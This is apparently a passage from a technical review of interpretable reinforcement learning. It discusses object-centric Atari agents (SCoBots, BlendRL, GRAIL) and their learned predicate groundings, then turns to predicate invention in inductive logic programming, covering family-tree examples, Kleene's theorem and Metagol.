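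Subtracting quantities without considering what they measure can also produce results that mean nothing to a person. The same method reproduced a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize with 100% accuracy, but the resulting program tests nitrogen minus the number of days since planting. The rule can be defined in that vocabulary, but its connection to farming takes some effort to see.

### Learning to subtract

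The weights in the formula for h show that a network can compute a distance from coordinates, but training may not produce such weights. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames, with five runs per game. Some agents received each object's position on the screen, while others received its position and velocity relative to an anchor object, usually the player.

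They tried a plain network like the SCoBots' selector and a transformer, which treats the objects as a set and compares each with the others. Their score is the mean of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. Relative positions raised it from 0.62 to 0.77 for the plain network and from 0.54 to 1.10 for the transformer. Pixel-based agents scored 0.69, so object-based agents beat them only when people supplied relative positions. A few games, including Asterix, account for much of the transformer's larger gain.

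In a further test, Derstroff and colleagues added the same offset to every coordinate, which moves the whole scene but leaves all distances unchanged. An agent that used only differences between coordinates would play as before. Given screen positions, the plain network lost 44% of its score and the transformer lost 50%, so both had come to depend on where things happened on the screen. Given relative positions, they lost 5% and about 1%. These small losses are due to chance, because the shift did not change the inputs.

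This limits what the SCoBots ablation can show. If a neural selector's score doesn't drop without relations, the selector may have learned to compute them itself, or it may have learned separate responses for different parts of the screen. Scores in the unaltered game can't distinguish between these explanations. Supplying the relations doesn't show what the agent relies on either, because the SCoBots also received raw positions and could use both. With three runs per game, the ablation could also easily miss a gain as small as the one from 0.62 to 0.77.

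The choice of anchor matters as much as the decision to use one. In Tag, a simple test world where the agent chases a moving target among distractors, agents made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target. They made only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a distractor, compared with 1.8 when they were given screen positions instead. Subtracting one entry from another recovers the displacement from player to target in any of these descriptions (up to a rotation, since the objects in Tag have a heading), but most of the agents failed to learn to use this information within 3 million steps.

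### Which relations the designers kept

Delfosse and colleagues list the relations they kept for each guided agent. These are the relations that people who knew the games thought an agent would need.

| Relation | Games in which the guided agents kept it |
|---|---|
| Directed distance | all except Seaquest |
| Velocity | Asterix, Kangaroo, Pong, Skiing |
| Speed | Freeway, Tennis |
| Only the closest objects | Bowling and Freeway (4 objects), Kangaroo and Skiing (2) |
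| Trajectory | Tennis |
| Center | Skiing |
| Straight-line distance | none |
| Color | none |

Most of these choices are easy to understand. The center of the line between two flags is where a skier should pass, and a tennis player has to get to where the ball is going. Straight-line distance adds little once both directed distances are present. Pruning also shortened training, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. Training a Kangaroo agent took about 6 hours with the pruned vocabulary and 21 with the full one.

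People can prune the vocabulary too much, though. In Boxing, the score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 when they removed speed, velocity and the objects' previous positions. Without previous positions, an approaching opponent looks the same as a retreating one at the same spot. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024), pruning the vocabulary also lowered the Boxing score, from 93.0 to 78.8. The missing motion information is a plausible cause, but nobody restored it on its own to check.

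The Seaquest results are hard to reconcile. The guided agents had no relations there, only each object's class, orientation, and current and previous position. They scored 2,411, more than double the 1,055 of the unguided agents with every relation. Yet Seaquest is also the only game where removing the relations hurt the neural selector. The guided agents had no color values to process either, and an agent with fewer inputs may learn faster, but that hardly seems enough to turn a loss into such a large gain. The list of the guided agents' inputs may contain a mistake. Either way, the only evidence that neural selectors need explicit relations in these games is weak.

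### Distances in a maze

None of the nine games requires the agent to find its way through a maze. Delfosse and colleagues name Ms. Pac-Man as a game their extraction of objects and relations doesn't yet cover, because the agent has to navigate between walls. Kohler and colleagues add that object detectors can treat those walls as part of the background, in which case the agent's vocabulary doesn't include them.

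Distances leave out walls here, as they did for the agent that had to go up when its way was blocked. A single "path clear" predicate would no longer be enough. If a wall separates Ms. Pac-Man from a pellet 8 pixels to her left, the way around might be 60 pixels long and begin with a move to the right. An agent that receives screen positions could use them to memorize a fixed maze. Relative positions discard that information unless the list of objects includes landmarks, and Derstroff and colleagues expect their method's advantage to shrink where the layout of the screen is part of the task.

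Listing the walls as objects would let the agent see which neighboring cells are blocked. To choose a route, the agent also has to know whether a chain of open cells, of any length, leads to the pellet, and fixed relational languages have trouble expressing that. A designer could write a relational function that searches the maze and returns the length of the shortest route. The SCoBots' design doesn't rule this out, but the function would then do most of the navigation, and a readable tree that used its output would explain only the rest of the agent's decision-making.

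Kohler and colleagues mention a simpler omission, the level of the oxygen bar in Seaquest, which shows how much oxygen the submarine has left. If the object list leaves out this level, the agent cannot learn to surface in time, whatever relations it has between submarines, divers and sharks.

### When the object list is wrong

Neural selectors coped with simulated detection errors in every game except Kangaroo, although relations magnify such errors. If the errors in two positions are independent, each with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the error in the distance between them has a standard deviation of

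$$\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.2 \text{ pixels}.$$

The same holds for an object's movement from one step to the next. An object that moved 4 pixels may seem to have stood still or to have moved 8. With 5% of objects missing, both objects in a pair are present about 90% of the time (0.95²), so about one distance in ten is missing. The agents may have coped because they act many times a second and can correct a bad move at the next step, if the errors change from moment to moment.

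Grandien and colleagues replaced the readout from memory with a network that learned to find objects in unlabeled images. In Skiing, this detector often classified trees as the player. They judged it unsuitable for training an agent on that game, which they also set aside because its delayed reward makes it hard to learn. In Pong, neural selectors with the full vocabulary scored 17.4 with the true objects and 16.8 with the learned detector. In Boxing, their score fell from 93.0 to 65.0, although the detector was more accurate on Boxing than on Pong. A detector's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an agent will play with it.

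They also converted the networks into sets of if-then rules. With learned detection, the best rule sets scored 14.4 in Pong and 51.8 in Boxing, against 16.4 and 90.3 for pixel-based agents. The Pong rules needed a pruned vocabulary and scored −7.6 with the full vocabulary, while the Boxing rules did better with the full vocabulary. Each figure is an average over only five episodes, so small differences mean little, but the gap in Boxing is large.

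Deciding which object is which is another problem. The relations refer to numbered slots, such as "enemy 1" and "enemy 2", and Grandien and colleagues fill the slots in order of closeness to a key object such as the player. When two enemies swap places in that order, the distance to "enemy 1" changes abruptly even though no object on the screen has jumped. A missing object is recorded as zeros, but zero can also be a real value, such as the vertical distance between two objects at the same height. Derstroff and colleagues measured how much agents depend on stable slots by shuffling the object list during play. Plain networks lost between 85% and 93% of their score, with or without relative positions, while the transformers, which ignore the order of the list, lost almost nothing.

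## Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing: an agent that learns what "left of" means

The SCoBots' relations were fixed formulas, so training could change how an agent used the distance to a ladder but not how it computed that distance. Everyday phrases such as "left of" have no single formula, and the most useful meaning depends on the game. In Kangaroo, a player who is left of a ladder but one floor below it can't get there by walking right, so the phrase helps in choosing a move only if it also requires the same floor. In Seaquest, a submarine collecting divers can move in every direction, so a difference in height doesn't matter. In Skiing, the player has to know which side of a flag to steer toward before reaching it. A vocabulary can therefore contain the right word but give it a grounding, or working definition, that doesn't fit the game. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) built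 an agent that learns the groundings of its relations by playing.

### Policies made of weighted rules

GRAIL extends a series of agents whose policies are lists of logic rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". Each rule has a condition made up of predicates and a conclusion that is an action. Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments, which would usually have no effect on a rule whose conditions are either true or false. These agents therefore give each predicate a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and each rule an adjustable weight.

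Jiang and Luo brought this method to reinforcement learning with NLRL, the block-stacking agent from the first section. NLRL generates candidate rules from templates, and training shifts weight toward the rules that lead to reward. It can also invent auxiliary predicates, as some later learners do. A hand-written program supplied the facts about which block sat on which. Jiang and Luo pointed out that a neural network could do this instead, but they kept the program for simplicity.

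The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced NUDGE, which uses a trained neural agent to narrow the search. NUDGE starts with simple rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules whose action probabilities best match the neural agent's. It then trains the weights of those rules. In Loot, a small game about opening chests with keys, NUDGE scored 5.7. The same rules with every weight fixed at 1 scored 0.5, about the same as random play.

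NUDGE's predicates and their groundings stay fixed unless people edit them. In the game 3Fishes, the player's fish eats a smaller fish and avoids a bigger one. In one variant, color determines which fish is edible, so the researchers replaced the size predicate with a color predicate. Without retraining, the agent scored 3.3, against −0.4 for a neural agent, which people could not edit this way. The repair depended on someone knowing which predicate the new game needed. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues also acknowledge that NUDGE needs a language with enough predicates and objects to approximate the neural policy.

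### BlendRL: rules plus a network that sees the screen

*BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) combines a rule-based policy with a neural one. One rule for Kangaroo, with a weight of 0.74, is to go right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same floor as it. Suppose the groundings give these two conditions values of 0.8 and 0.9. BlendRL multiplies them to get 0.72, then multiplies by the rule's weight to get 0.53. It does this for every ladder and takes a smooth approximation of the highest value. It then uses a standard formula to turn the values for all the actions into probabilities.

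The neural policy chooses from the last few screen images instead. The agent's final action probabilities are a weighted average of the two policies,

$$\pi = \beta\,\pi_{neural} + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{logic},$$

where the blending weight β lies between 0 and 1. A second set of rules determines β from the same kind of predicates. In Kangaroo, a nearby monkey or coconut raises β, and it falls when nothing is around the player. Training also includes a small bonus for keeping β away from 0 and 1, so that the agent doesn't abandon either policy.

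The design offers one way to cope with a missing relation. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write the rules, and deliberately did not tell it that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo or shoot in Seaquest, so the neural policy had to learn these skills. BlendRL scored 12,619 in Kangaroo and 4,204 in Seaquest, while NUDGE scored 3,058 and 64 with the same rules and no neural policy. But whenever β is above zero, the agent can act differently in two states that agree on every predicate, so its choices can no longer be defined from the vocabulary.

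The comparison with pixel-based agents is less reliable. Their scores, 790 and 837, are identical to those in the SCoBots study, which used the ordinary games, whereas BlendRL's version of Kangaroo had no falling coconuts, repeated the first level and started the player at random positions.

It isn't entirely clear who wrote BlendRL's groundings. Shindo and colleagues say GPT-4o wrote the Python functions, whereas the GRAIL paper calls them hand-crafted. *Learning Relational Concepts in Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Rößler, 2025), the master's thesis behind GRAIL, notes that experts may need to refine functions from a language model, so both descriptions may be partly right. Either way, the groundings did not change during training.

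In the code printed in the BlendRL paper, some functions don't match the names of their predicates. The function for "left of" also checks whether the ladder is on the player's level, although the rule has a separate condition for that. The function for "close by" gives higher values to more distant objects, and anything more than about five pixels away scores above 0.99. The agent that played Kangaroo apparently used a better version, because Rößler found that its values were high only near monkeys. But when Shindo, Rößler and colleagues plotted BlendRL's "close by" for enemies in Seaquest, the values were nearly the same everywhere. Reading the rule "use the neural policy when an enemy is close by" would not reveal this.

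### How GRAIL learns a grounding

GRAIL keeps BlendRL's overall design, with slightly simpler rules, and replaces the fixed function behind each spatial predicate with a small neural network. The network receives two numbers, the horizontal and vertical offsets between the player and one object, divided by the screen's width and height:

$$\Delta x = \frac{x_{player}-x_{object}}{W}, \qquad \Delta y = \frac{y_{player}-y_{object}}{H}.$$

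The network outputs a degree of truth. It has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and 2,305 adjustable numbers in total. Because it receives offsets instead of screen positions, it cannot learn a separate meaning of "left of" for each part of the screen.

Reward alone may produce a network that has little to do with its predicate's name, so GRAIL also uses a prior, an initial suggestion of what the predicate means. A language model, either GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, writes a short Python function that maps the same two offsets to a degree of truth. The prompts in Rößler's thesis contain quite a lot of information about the game, although Shindo, Rößler and colleagues describe the functions as generic. For Kangaroo, the prompts include the sizes of the screen, player and ladders, the fact that ladders lead to the platform above, and the purpose of each predicate, such as going right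 to reach the ladder.

During training, GRAIL compares the network with the prior on a grid of 49 by 49 offsets, or 2,401 points. If g is the prior's value at a point and v the network's, the alignment loss is

$$L_{align} = \frac{1}{2401}\sum_{i=1}^{2401} -\big[\,g_i \log v_i + (1-g_i)\log(1-v_i)\,\big],$$

averaged over all the predicates. Where the prior is 1, a network value of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1 and a value of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The full training objective is

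$$L = L_{play} + c\left(1 - a\,\frac{t}{T}\right) L_{align}.$$

The first term is BlendRL's usual objective, c sets the strength of the prior, and t counts the training steps up to the total T. The prior's influence stays constant if a = 0 and shrinks steadily to zero by the end of training (called annealing) if a = 1.

GRAIL trains in two stages because learning everything at once would be circular. The agent can't tell which rules are useful until it knows what their predicates mean, and it learns those meanings only through the rules. The first stage switches off the neural policy, fixes the rule weights and removes all enemies. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the child in Kangaroo and only for rescuing six divers in Seaquest. After 10 million steps, GRAIL freezes the groundings for movement. The second stage brings back the enemies and trains a new neural policy and the blending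 rules, including the groundings of predicates such as "close by", for 60 million steps.

### Scores without enemies

The first stage gives the cleanest comparison because the rule-based agents play without a neural policy and differ mainly in their groundings. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Groundings | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (BlendRL) | 3,683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 |
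| Learned, with Claude's prior (GRAIL) | 3,625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 |
| Learned, with GPT-4o's prior (GRAIL) | 3,540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 |
| Learned, without a prior | 1,280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 |
| GPT-4o's function, fixed | 1,112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 |
| Claude's function, fixed | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 |
| None (neural agent) | 1,045 ± 577 | 453 ± 93 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both the prior and the ability to depart from it. With only one of these, it reached about a third of the expert score or less. In Seaquest, reward alone was nearly enough, and runs without a prior scored within 3% of runs with the expert groundings.

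The systems scored similarly on Skiing, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better. GRAIL reached −5,021 with Claude's prior and −5,253 with GPT-4o's. When the functions were fixed, Claude's scored −5,388 and GPT-4o's scored −5,171, so GPT-4o's function did slightly better on its own than as a starting point for learning. The neural agent averaged −5,492, with a standard deviation of 2,496. The best result apart from GRAIL's was −5,086, with a standard deviation of 128.

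Small differences in these results are weak evidence. The researchers tried four strengths for the prior and reported the best, which slightly favors GRAIL with only three runs. Rößler's thesis has the same GRAIL scores but lower Seaquest baselines (863 for BlendRL's groundings and 103 for Claude's fixed function). By those figures, GRAIL with Claude's prior beat the expert groundings by 14%, but it has no such lead in the later paper. The large gaps in Kangaroo appear in both the thesis and the paper.

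### What the predicates came to mean

The researchers plotted each learned predicate as a heatmap showing how true it is at every player position. In Kangaroo, neither language model's function for "left of the ladder" was quite right. GPT-4o's covered nearly the full width of a floor, but its band was too narrow vertically. Claude's was about the right height, but cut off sharply when the player was some distance from the ladder. The learned versions formed bands along the ladder's own platform.

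The network never receives the platforms as input, but it can still learn "same floor" because the vertical offset to a ladder is enough to tell the floors apart. Learning can therefore also make up for a missing predicate. Rößler's rules for Kangaroo leave out the separate same-floor condition found in BlendRL's rules, and "left of" came to include it.

In Skiing, the region for "left of the flag" moved up the screen, to positions from which the skier has yet to reach the flag. It resembles "left of a flag that is still ahead", a better basis for steering than plain horizontal order. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues also explain that the proper reference point in Skiing is the midpoint between two flags. A network that receives the offset to one flag can't compute that midpoint, so people would have to supply it as an object of its own. (The guided SCoBots had a relational function for it.)

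These heatmaps come from the best run of each kind, although the researchers found similar patterns in the others.

In Kangaroo, the agent reached more goals as its groundings moved away from the prior and the alignment loss rose, with or without annealing. The fixed functions scored poorly, which also suggests that the agent had to depart from the prior, though the correlation alone doesn't show this. Without annealing, a prior strength of c = 1 kept the groundings too close to Claude's function, while values of 0.1 or less let some of them drift to the wrong ladders. Annealing made the choice of c less critical and sped up learning.

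In Seaquest, the agent with Claude's prior ended up with lower values for "left of the diver" and "higher than the diver" than for their opposites. When the submarine was between two divers, it therefore tended to go left or up instead of hesitating. It completed 23.6 six-diver rescues per episode, compared with 20.8 for GRAIL with GPT-4o's prior. The degrees of truth encoded a preference as well as a position, which is a mild form of leakage. Rößler doubts that the agent learned this preference from reward, because Claude's function for "left of" already had unusually low values.

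### Wrong ladders that still earned reward

Shindo, Rößler and colleagues justify the prior partly by the risk that an agent might swap "left" and "right". But with fixed rules, a complete swap would send the player the wrong way, so training on reward would discourage it. The bigger problem in Kangaroo is that the reward doesn't determine which ladder a predicate should refer to.

Rößler illustrates this with a player standing on the third of three ladders. The offsets to the ladders are (0, 100), (100, 50) and (0, 0), and climbing is a good move. The rule is to climb if the player is on any ladder, so its value rises if the network increases the value of "on the ladder" at any of the three offsets. The agent needs other experiences to find the right one. If it also learns that climbing is wrong in one state that contains the offset (0, 100) and in another that contains (100, 50), only (0,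 0) is left.

The formula that combines the ladders tends to increase a small accidental lead for the wrong ladder, which makes an early mistake hard to undo. With the smoothing value of 0.01 used in these experiments, a ladder's share of each update is proportional to exp(v/0.01), where v is its current degree of truth. If one ladder has a value of 0.55 and another 0.50, the first gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much of the update, or more than 99% of it.

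Kangaroo also gives the agent few chances to discover the mistake. Its ladders never move, so a player on the top ladder is always at the same offset from the bottom one. A network that has learned to check for that offset still recommends climbing at the right place. It goes wrong only where the player is at the same offset from some other ladder, and some of those places may be in mid-air or outside the level. Divers in Seaquest, by contrast, appear in changing numbers and arrangements, which Rößler suggests is why learning without a prior worked there.

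The three Kangaroo agents that were trained without a prior all learned wrong groundings. For one of them, "on the ladder" meant roughly "on the ladder two floors above this one". Yet all three reached the child when they started on the upper floor, and one also reached it from the middle floor. Their average score of 1,280 was higher than the neural agent's. Someone who read the rule "climb if on a ladder" and watched an agent climb the top ladder would have had no reason to doubt the grounding.

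Similar errors remained in some GRAIL runs, mostly when the prior was weak. In some heatmaps, "left of the ladder" was true beside a ladder on another platform. In others, "on the ladder" had higher values on the top platform no matter which ladder it referred to, perhaps because reaching the top earned so much reward.

The mistake resembles the one in Pong, where two quantities moved together and the agent used the unintended one. In Pong, a person could find the mistake by reading the policy, because the opponent's paddle appeared in the decision tree. Here the rule contains the intended name, and the mistake is inside the network that gives the name its meaning. A heatmap or a test with the ladders moved can reveal the mistake.

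### The full games: higher scores, fewer goals

The second stage put the enemies back in the game. The goal was again to reach the child in Kangaroo or rescue six divers in Seaquest, but a high score no longer meant that an agent had reached the goal.

| Agent | Kangaroo score | Kangaroo goals | Seaquest score | Seaquest goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural only | 2,589 ± 82 | 0.65 | 2,216 ± 1,210 | 0 |
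| BlendRL | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL, GPT-4o's prior | 4,993 ± 4,619 | 0.66 | 334 ± 54 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL, Claude's prior | 8,155 ± 4,615 | 0.79 | 868 ± 447 | 0.87 |

GRAIL with Claude's prior had the highest average score in Kangaroo, but it reached the child less than a quarter as often as BlendRL. Its scores also varied so much between runs that the lead is uncertain. In Seaquest, only GRAIL completed any rescues, but it scored much lower. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues attribute the rescues to the learned concepts. That explanation can hold only if the rule-based policy had a real share in the decisions.

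The GRAIL paper doesn't report the blending weights for these runs, but Rößler's thesis, which contains the same scores, does. In the episodes plotted there, β is mostly above 0.5, so the neural policy dominated. In Kangaroo, training reduced the weight of the only rule favoring the logic policy to 0.01, while the rule that hands control to the neural policy near a monkey had a weight of 1. In Seaquest, the three rules favoring the logic policy had weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.24. Rößler concludes that the logic policy contributed little to the results in Seaquest and that neither game produced a useful division of labor.

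The learned groundings contributed to this. In Kangaroo, the agent learned to stand at the far right and punch monkeys as they came down from above. "Close by" came to include monkeys on the next floor up, which kept the neural policy in control while the agent waited. In Seaquest, "close by" came to cover almost the whole screen. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues interpret this wider region as a sensible adjustment to enemies that enter from the sides. Rößler's earlier interpretation, that it keeps the neural policy active even when enemies are far away, fits the rule weights better.

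A reward of 20 for each goal and 1 for any other scoring event was meant to prevent this, but the frequent small rewards evidently still outweighed the large ones. The groundings had adapted to the reward as intended. In the first stage, the reward came only from the goals, and the learned meanings mostly stayed close to the words. In the second, it also came from punching and shooting, and "close by" came to mean something more like "keep fighting".

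### The list of predicates stayed the same

GRAIL learned what its predicates meant, but people and language models had already chosen the predicates and how the rules used them. An anonymous reviewer for the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* therefore described the method as calibrating given predicates to an environment, and recommended a major revision of the paper's claims. Even the runs without a prior kept all the predicates and rules. The reviewer suggested deliberately assigning the language model's functions to the wrong predicates, to measure how much of the result comes from the priors and how much from playing the games.

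The fixed inputs limit what new groundings can add. For each object, a spatial predicate depends only on the offset to the player, so it has the same values in any two states with the same objects at the same offsets, whatever the network has learned. "Left of" could learn to include "same floor" because the offset contains the necessary information. But "close by" can't learn to distinguish an approaching missile from one that has just passed, although Rößler lists a missile's path and speed among the things a good grounding should consider. It also couldn't detect a wall between the player and an object.

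Designers could give the networks more inputs, but comparing them with the prior would soon require much more computation. At the same resolution, a grid over four inputs instead of two has 49⁴ points, or about 5.8 million. The language model would also have to write a sensible function of all four inputs. Changing the inputs still wouldn't provide a rule for an action missing from the rule list, such as punching. BlendRL and GRAIL left those actions to the neural policy. None of the GRAIL experiments removed a predicate such as "on the ladder" to test whether the agent needed it.

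## Family relations: when a logic learner needs a predicate it was not given

GRAIL could adjust what its predicates meant, but it could not add new ones. Researchers in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn logical rules from examples, have worked since 1988 on learners that can add predicates. Many of the field's textbook examples use family trees, which are small enough that a reader can check by hand whether the learner needs a new predicate.

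*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) divides a learning task into three parts. The background knowledge is a list of facts, such as mother(ann, bob), which means Ann is Bob's mother. The examples are further statements, some true and some false, and the learned rules must imply the true ones but not the false ones. The hypothesis space contains every set of rules the learner may consider. It would be infinite without restrictions, so people limit it, for instance by capping the number of conditions in a rule.

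A typical rule looks like this:

```
grandparent(A,B) ← mother(A,C), mother(C,B)
```

The part to the left of the arrow is true whenever every condition on the right is true. A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of some person C and C is the mother of B. Logicians call such a rule a clause and each predicate with its arguments a literal, so this clause has three literals.

### Seven literals instead of twelve

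Suppose a learner has to define "grandparent" and the background contains only "mother" and "father" facts. It needs one clause for each combination:

```
grandparent(A,B) ← mother(A,C), mother(C,B)
grandparent(A,B) ← mother(A,C), father(C,B)
grandparent(A,B) ← father(A,C), mother(C,B)
grandparent(A,B) ← father(A,C), father(C,B)
```

That makes four clauses and 12 literals. A learner capable of predicate invention can introduce a predicate of its own, here called inv:

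```
inv(A,C) ← mother(A,C)
inv(A,C) ← father(A,C)
grandparent(A,B) ← inv(A,C), inv(C,B)
```

The program now has three clauses and 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 literals. A person would call the new predicate "parent". Defining a relative n generations back takes 2ⁿ clauses of n + 1 literals each without "parent", but only n + 5 literals in total with it. At ten generations, that is 11,264 literals against 15. Shorter programs are also easier to find, because search effort often depends on the size of the smallest solution.

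Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, distinguish two reasons for inventing a predicate. Invention is *necessary* if the hypothesis space contains no solution without an invented predicate. It is *useful* if some solution with an invented predicate has fewer literals than every solution without one. (The printed definition omits "without one", which would require a solution to have fewer literals than itself.) In the grandparent task, inventing "parent" is useful because it shortens the program from 12 literals to 7, but it is not necessary because the four-clause program also works.

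Even specialists can mistake a useful predicate for a necessary one. A learner given only "father" and "mother" facts can learn "ancestor" without inventing "parent", although Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2015) write in *Meta-interpretive learning of higher-order dyadic datalog* that it must invent it. The learner can use two clauses to define mothers and fathers as ancestors, and two more to define a mother or father of an ancestor as an ancestor. These four clauses contain 10 literals. Inventing "parent" also takes four clauses but 9 literals, so it saves one literal.

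### Limits that make a predicate necessary

Whether a learner needs a new predicate depends on its hypothesis space. A learner limited to three clauses cannot use the four-clause definition of "grandparent". No shorter definition works without a new predicate, because a clause that requires a mother's mother does not cover a father's mother. The learner then needs "parent", although the family facts have not changed.

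A limit on the length of clauses can have the same effect. Muggleton and colleagues allow at most two conditions per clause. A great-grandparent is three steps away, so no permitted clause can reach one using only "mother" and "father". Their learner solved the task by inventing two predicates:

```
ggparent(A,B) ← inv1(A,C), inv2(C,B)
inv1(A,B) ← inv2(A,C), inv2(C,B)
inv2(A,B) ← father(A,B)
inv2(A,B) ← mother(A,B)
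```

Here inv1 means "grandparent" and inv2 means "parent".

*Unfolding* removes both invented predicates by replacing each one with its definition wherever it occurs. The resulting program is longer but has the same consequences. Such predicates are necessary only because the rules have a size limit.

Unfolding fails when a predicate's definition refers to itself. Suppose the learner must identify people with both a sailor and a baker among their ancestors. The background contains "parent", "sailor" and "baker" facts.

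```
target(X) ← inv(Y,X), sailor(Y), inv(Z,X), baker(Z)
inv(A,B) ← parent(A,B)
inv(A,B) ← parent(A,C), inv(C,B)
```

The invented predicate means "ancestor". Without it, a clause can follow each family line for only a fixed number of generations, and the sailor may be further back than that. Letting the target refer to itself doesn't help, because if the sailor is on the mother's side and the baker on the father's, there may be nobody earlier in either line who has both as ancestors. A rule that works in families of any size therefore needs the new predicate, however long its clauses are.

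### What Kleene proved

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1952 that adding new predicates can turn an infinite description of a theory into a finite one. A theory is finitely axiomatizable if a finite list of sentences, the axioms, implies every sentence in the theory and no others in the theory's language.

The theory that there are infinitely many things is a simple example. In a language that can express only whether two things are identical, it needs an endless list of axioms: there are at least two things, at least three, and so on. Any finite part of the list could be true in a large enough finite world. With a new two-place predicate, "before", three axioms are enough:

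1. Nothing is before itself.
2. If x is before y and y is before z, then x is before z.
3. Everything is before something.

A finite world would contain a last thing, which contradicts the third axiom. One-place predicates such as "red" can't rule out finite worlds, however many we add.

Pakhomov and Visser (2017), in *On a Question of Krajewski's*, state the exact conditions under which adding predicates to a theory's language allows a finite list of axioms to imply the same sentences of the original language as the theory does. The theory must be recursively enumerable, meaning that a program with unlimited time could list all its consequences. At least one new predicate must take two or more arguments. If the language includes identity, the theory must also have no finite models (finite worlds in which all its sentences are true) or only finitely many, counting those with the same structure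 as one.

Zach outlines the proof in *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols*. The new predicates describe enough arithmetic to represent sentences as numbers. One predicate picks out the numbers of true sentences, and another picks out the numbers of the theory's axioms. A single sentence stating that all the axioms are true can then replace the infinite list.

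Stahl's *Predicate Invention in ILP* applied the theorem to learning by treating all the true facts about a target as a theory. If a program can list these facts, some finite set of sentences with suitable new predicates implies them all. Stahl's later work gives the example of multiplying whole numbers. A learner that has only "multiply", zero and "the next number" can't find a finite set of clauses for multiplication. Once it invents "add", it can define (x + 1) × y as x × y plus y.

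Kleene's proof is of little practical help to a learner. It introduces new predicates whether or not the theory needs them, and Stahl points out that it offers no practical way to find a short set of rules. The proof also assumes that sentences can take any form, whereas learners search a restricted space.

Stahl also showed that no general procedure can decide whether a vocabulary is sufficient. The facts come from a program that lists them one by one, possibly forever, and by Rice's theorem, no program can determine such properties of what an arbitrary program will eventually list. When the hypothesis space is finite, the learner can easily find the answer by trying every set of rules in it. Otherwise, it has to guess. The system Mendel, for example, treated a predicate as missing when its rules grew beyond a fixed size.

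With finitely many examples, a learner can also use the trivial solution of listing the positive examples as rules. This requires no new predicates, but the list does not cover any new cases.

### Rule languages that invention cannot rescue

In *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming*, Stahl calls predicate invention useful for a language if new predicates can make at least one failed learning task succeed while the enlarged language obeys the same restrictions as the original. Stahl's "useful" is closer to what Cropper and Morel call "necessary", because shortening a program that already works doesn't count. Invention is not useful in this sense for three restricted languages, all of which allow names for particular objects but no functions, such as "the next number", that build new objects.

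One of these languages requires every variable in a clause's conditions to also appear in its conclusion. With "parent" as background, the learner can't define "grandparent", because the definition must mention a third person. Inventing a predicate doesn't help, because its clauses can't introduce that person either. A new predicate that refers to itself can only rearrange the people it started with in finitely many ways, so the learner could write out all the cases without it.

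Another language allows only one-place predicates. A condition about someone who doesn't appear in the conclusion, such as "someone is a baker", is either true in every case or false in every case. The learner can delete the condition if it is true, or the whole clause if it is false. The remaining clauses obey the previous restriction, so the same argument applies.

The most surprising case is the full function-free language, which allows extra people in the conditions and predicates with any number of arguments. Stahl proves in *Properties of Inductive Logic Programming in Function-Free Horn Logic* that if the task contains n named objects, the learner never needs a clause with more than n variables. A clause with m variables, where m is greater than n, must assign the same object to at least two of them, so the learner can replace it with at most nᵐ versions that use n variables or fewer.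 This leaves finitely many clauses to consider, and the learner can write out any recursive predicate in full. In a family of five, a line of ancestors has at most four steps, so "ancestor" means a chain of one to four parents.

Such a program may fail when a sixth person joins the family. Stahl acknowledges that a learner may need new predicates if its rules must also work for people who were not in the original task. Stahl's example is "male ancestor", but a learner can define this without inventing "ancestor", because "male ancestor" can be defined in terms of itself. A man is a male ancestor of his children, and also of the children of anyone he is a male ancestor of. The task with the sailor and the baker is a better example.

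Negation also makes invention more powerful in function-free languages. Cerna and Cropper (2024), in *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention*, use the game Zendo, in which players guess a hidden rule about arrangements of pieces. Ordinary clauses can state that there is a red cone, but have trouble stating that all the cones are red. Their learner, NOPI, does so in two clauses:

```
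f(S) ← scene(S), not inv(S)
inv(S) ← cone(S,P), not red(P)
```

The invented predicate means "some cone is not red", and the other clause requires this to be false. Without the invented predicate, a learner would need separate rules for two red cones, three red cones and so on. The same construction would have given Jiang and Luo's block-stacking agent its "top" predicate, with "some block is on this one" as the invented predicate.

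### How Metagol and POPPI search

Metagol, the system of Muggleton and colleagues, relies on templates called metarules. Its chain metarule is

$$P(x,y) \leftarrow Q(x,z),\; R(z,y),$$

where P, Q and R stand for predicates the system has yet to choose. Metagol takes a positive example and tries to prove it. It finds a metarule whose conclusion fits the example, fills the empty places with known or new predicates, and then tries to prove the conditions in the same way. If it gets stuck, it goes back and makes a different choice. It keeps the choices that led to a proof, and these become the learned rules.

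The system looks for a program with one clause, then two, and so on, so the first solution it finds has as few clauses as possible. When it allows i clauses, the program can use up to i − 1 new predicate names. It found the great-grandparent program above when it allowed four clauses.

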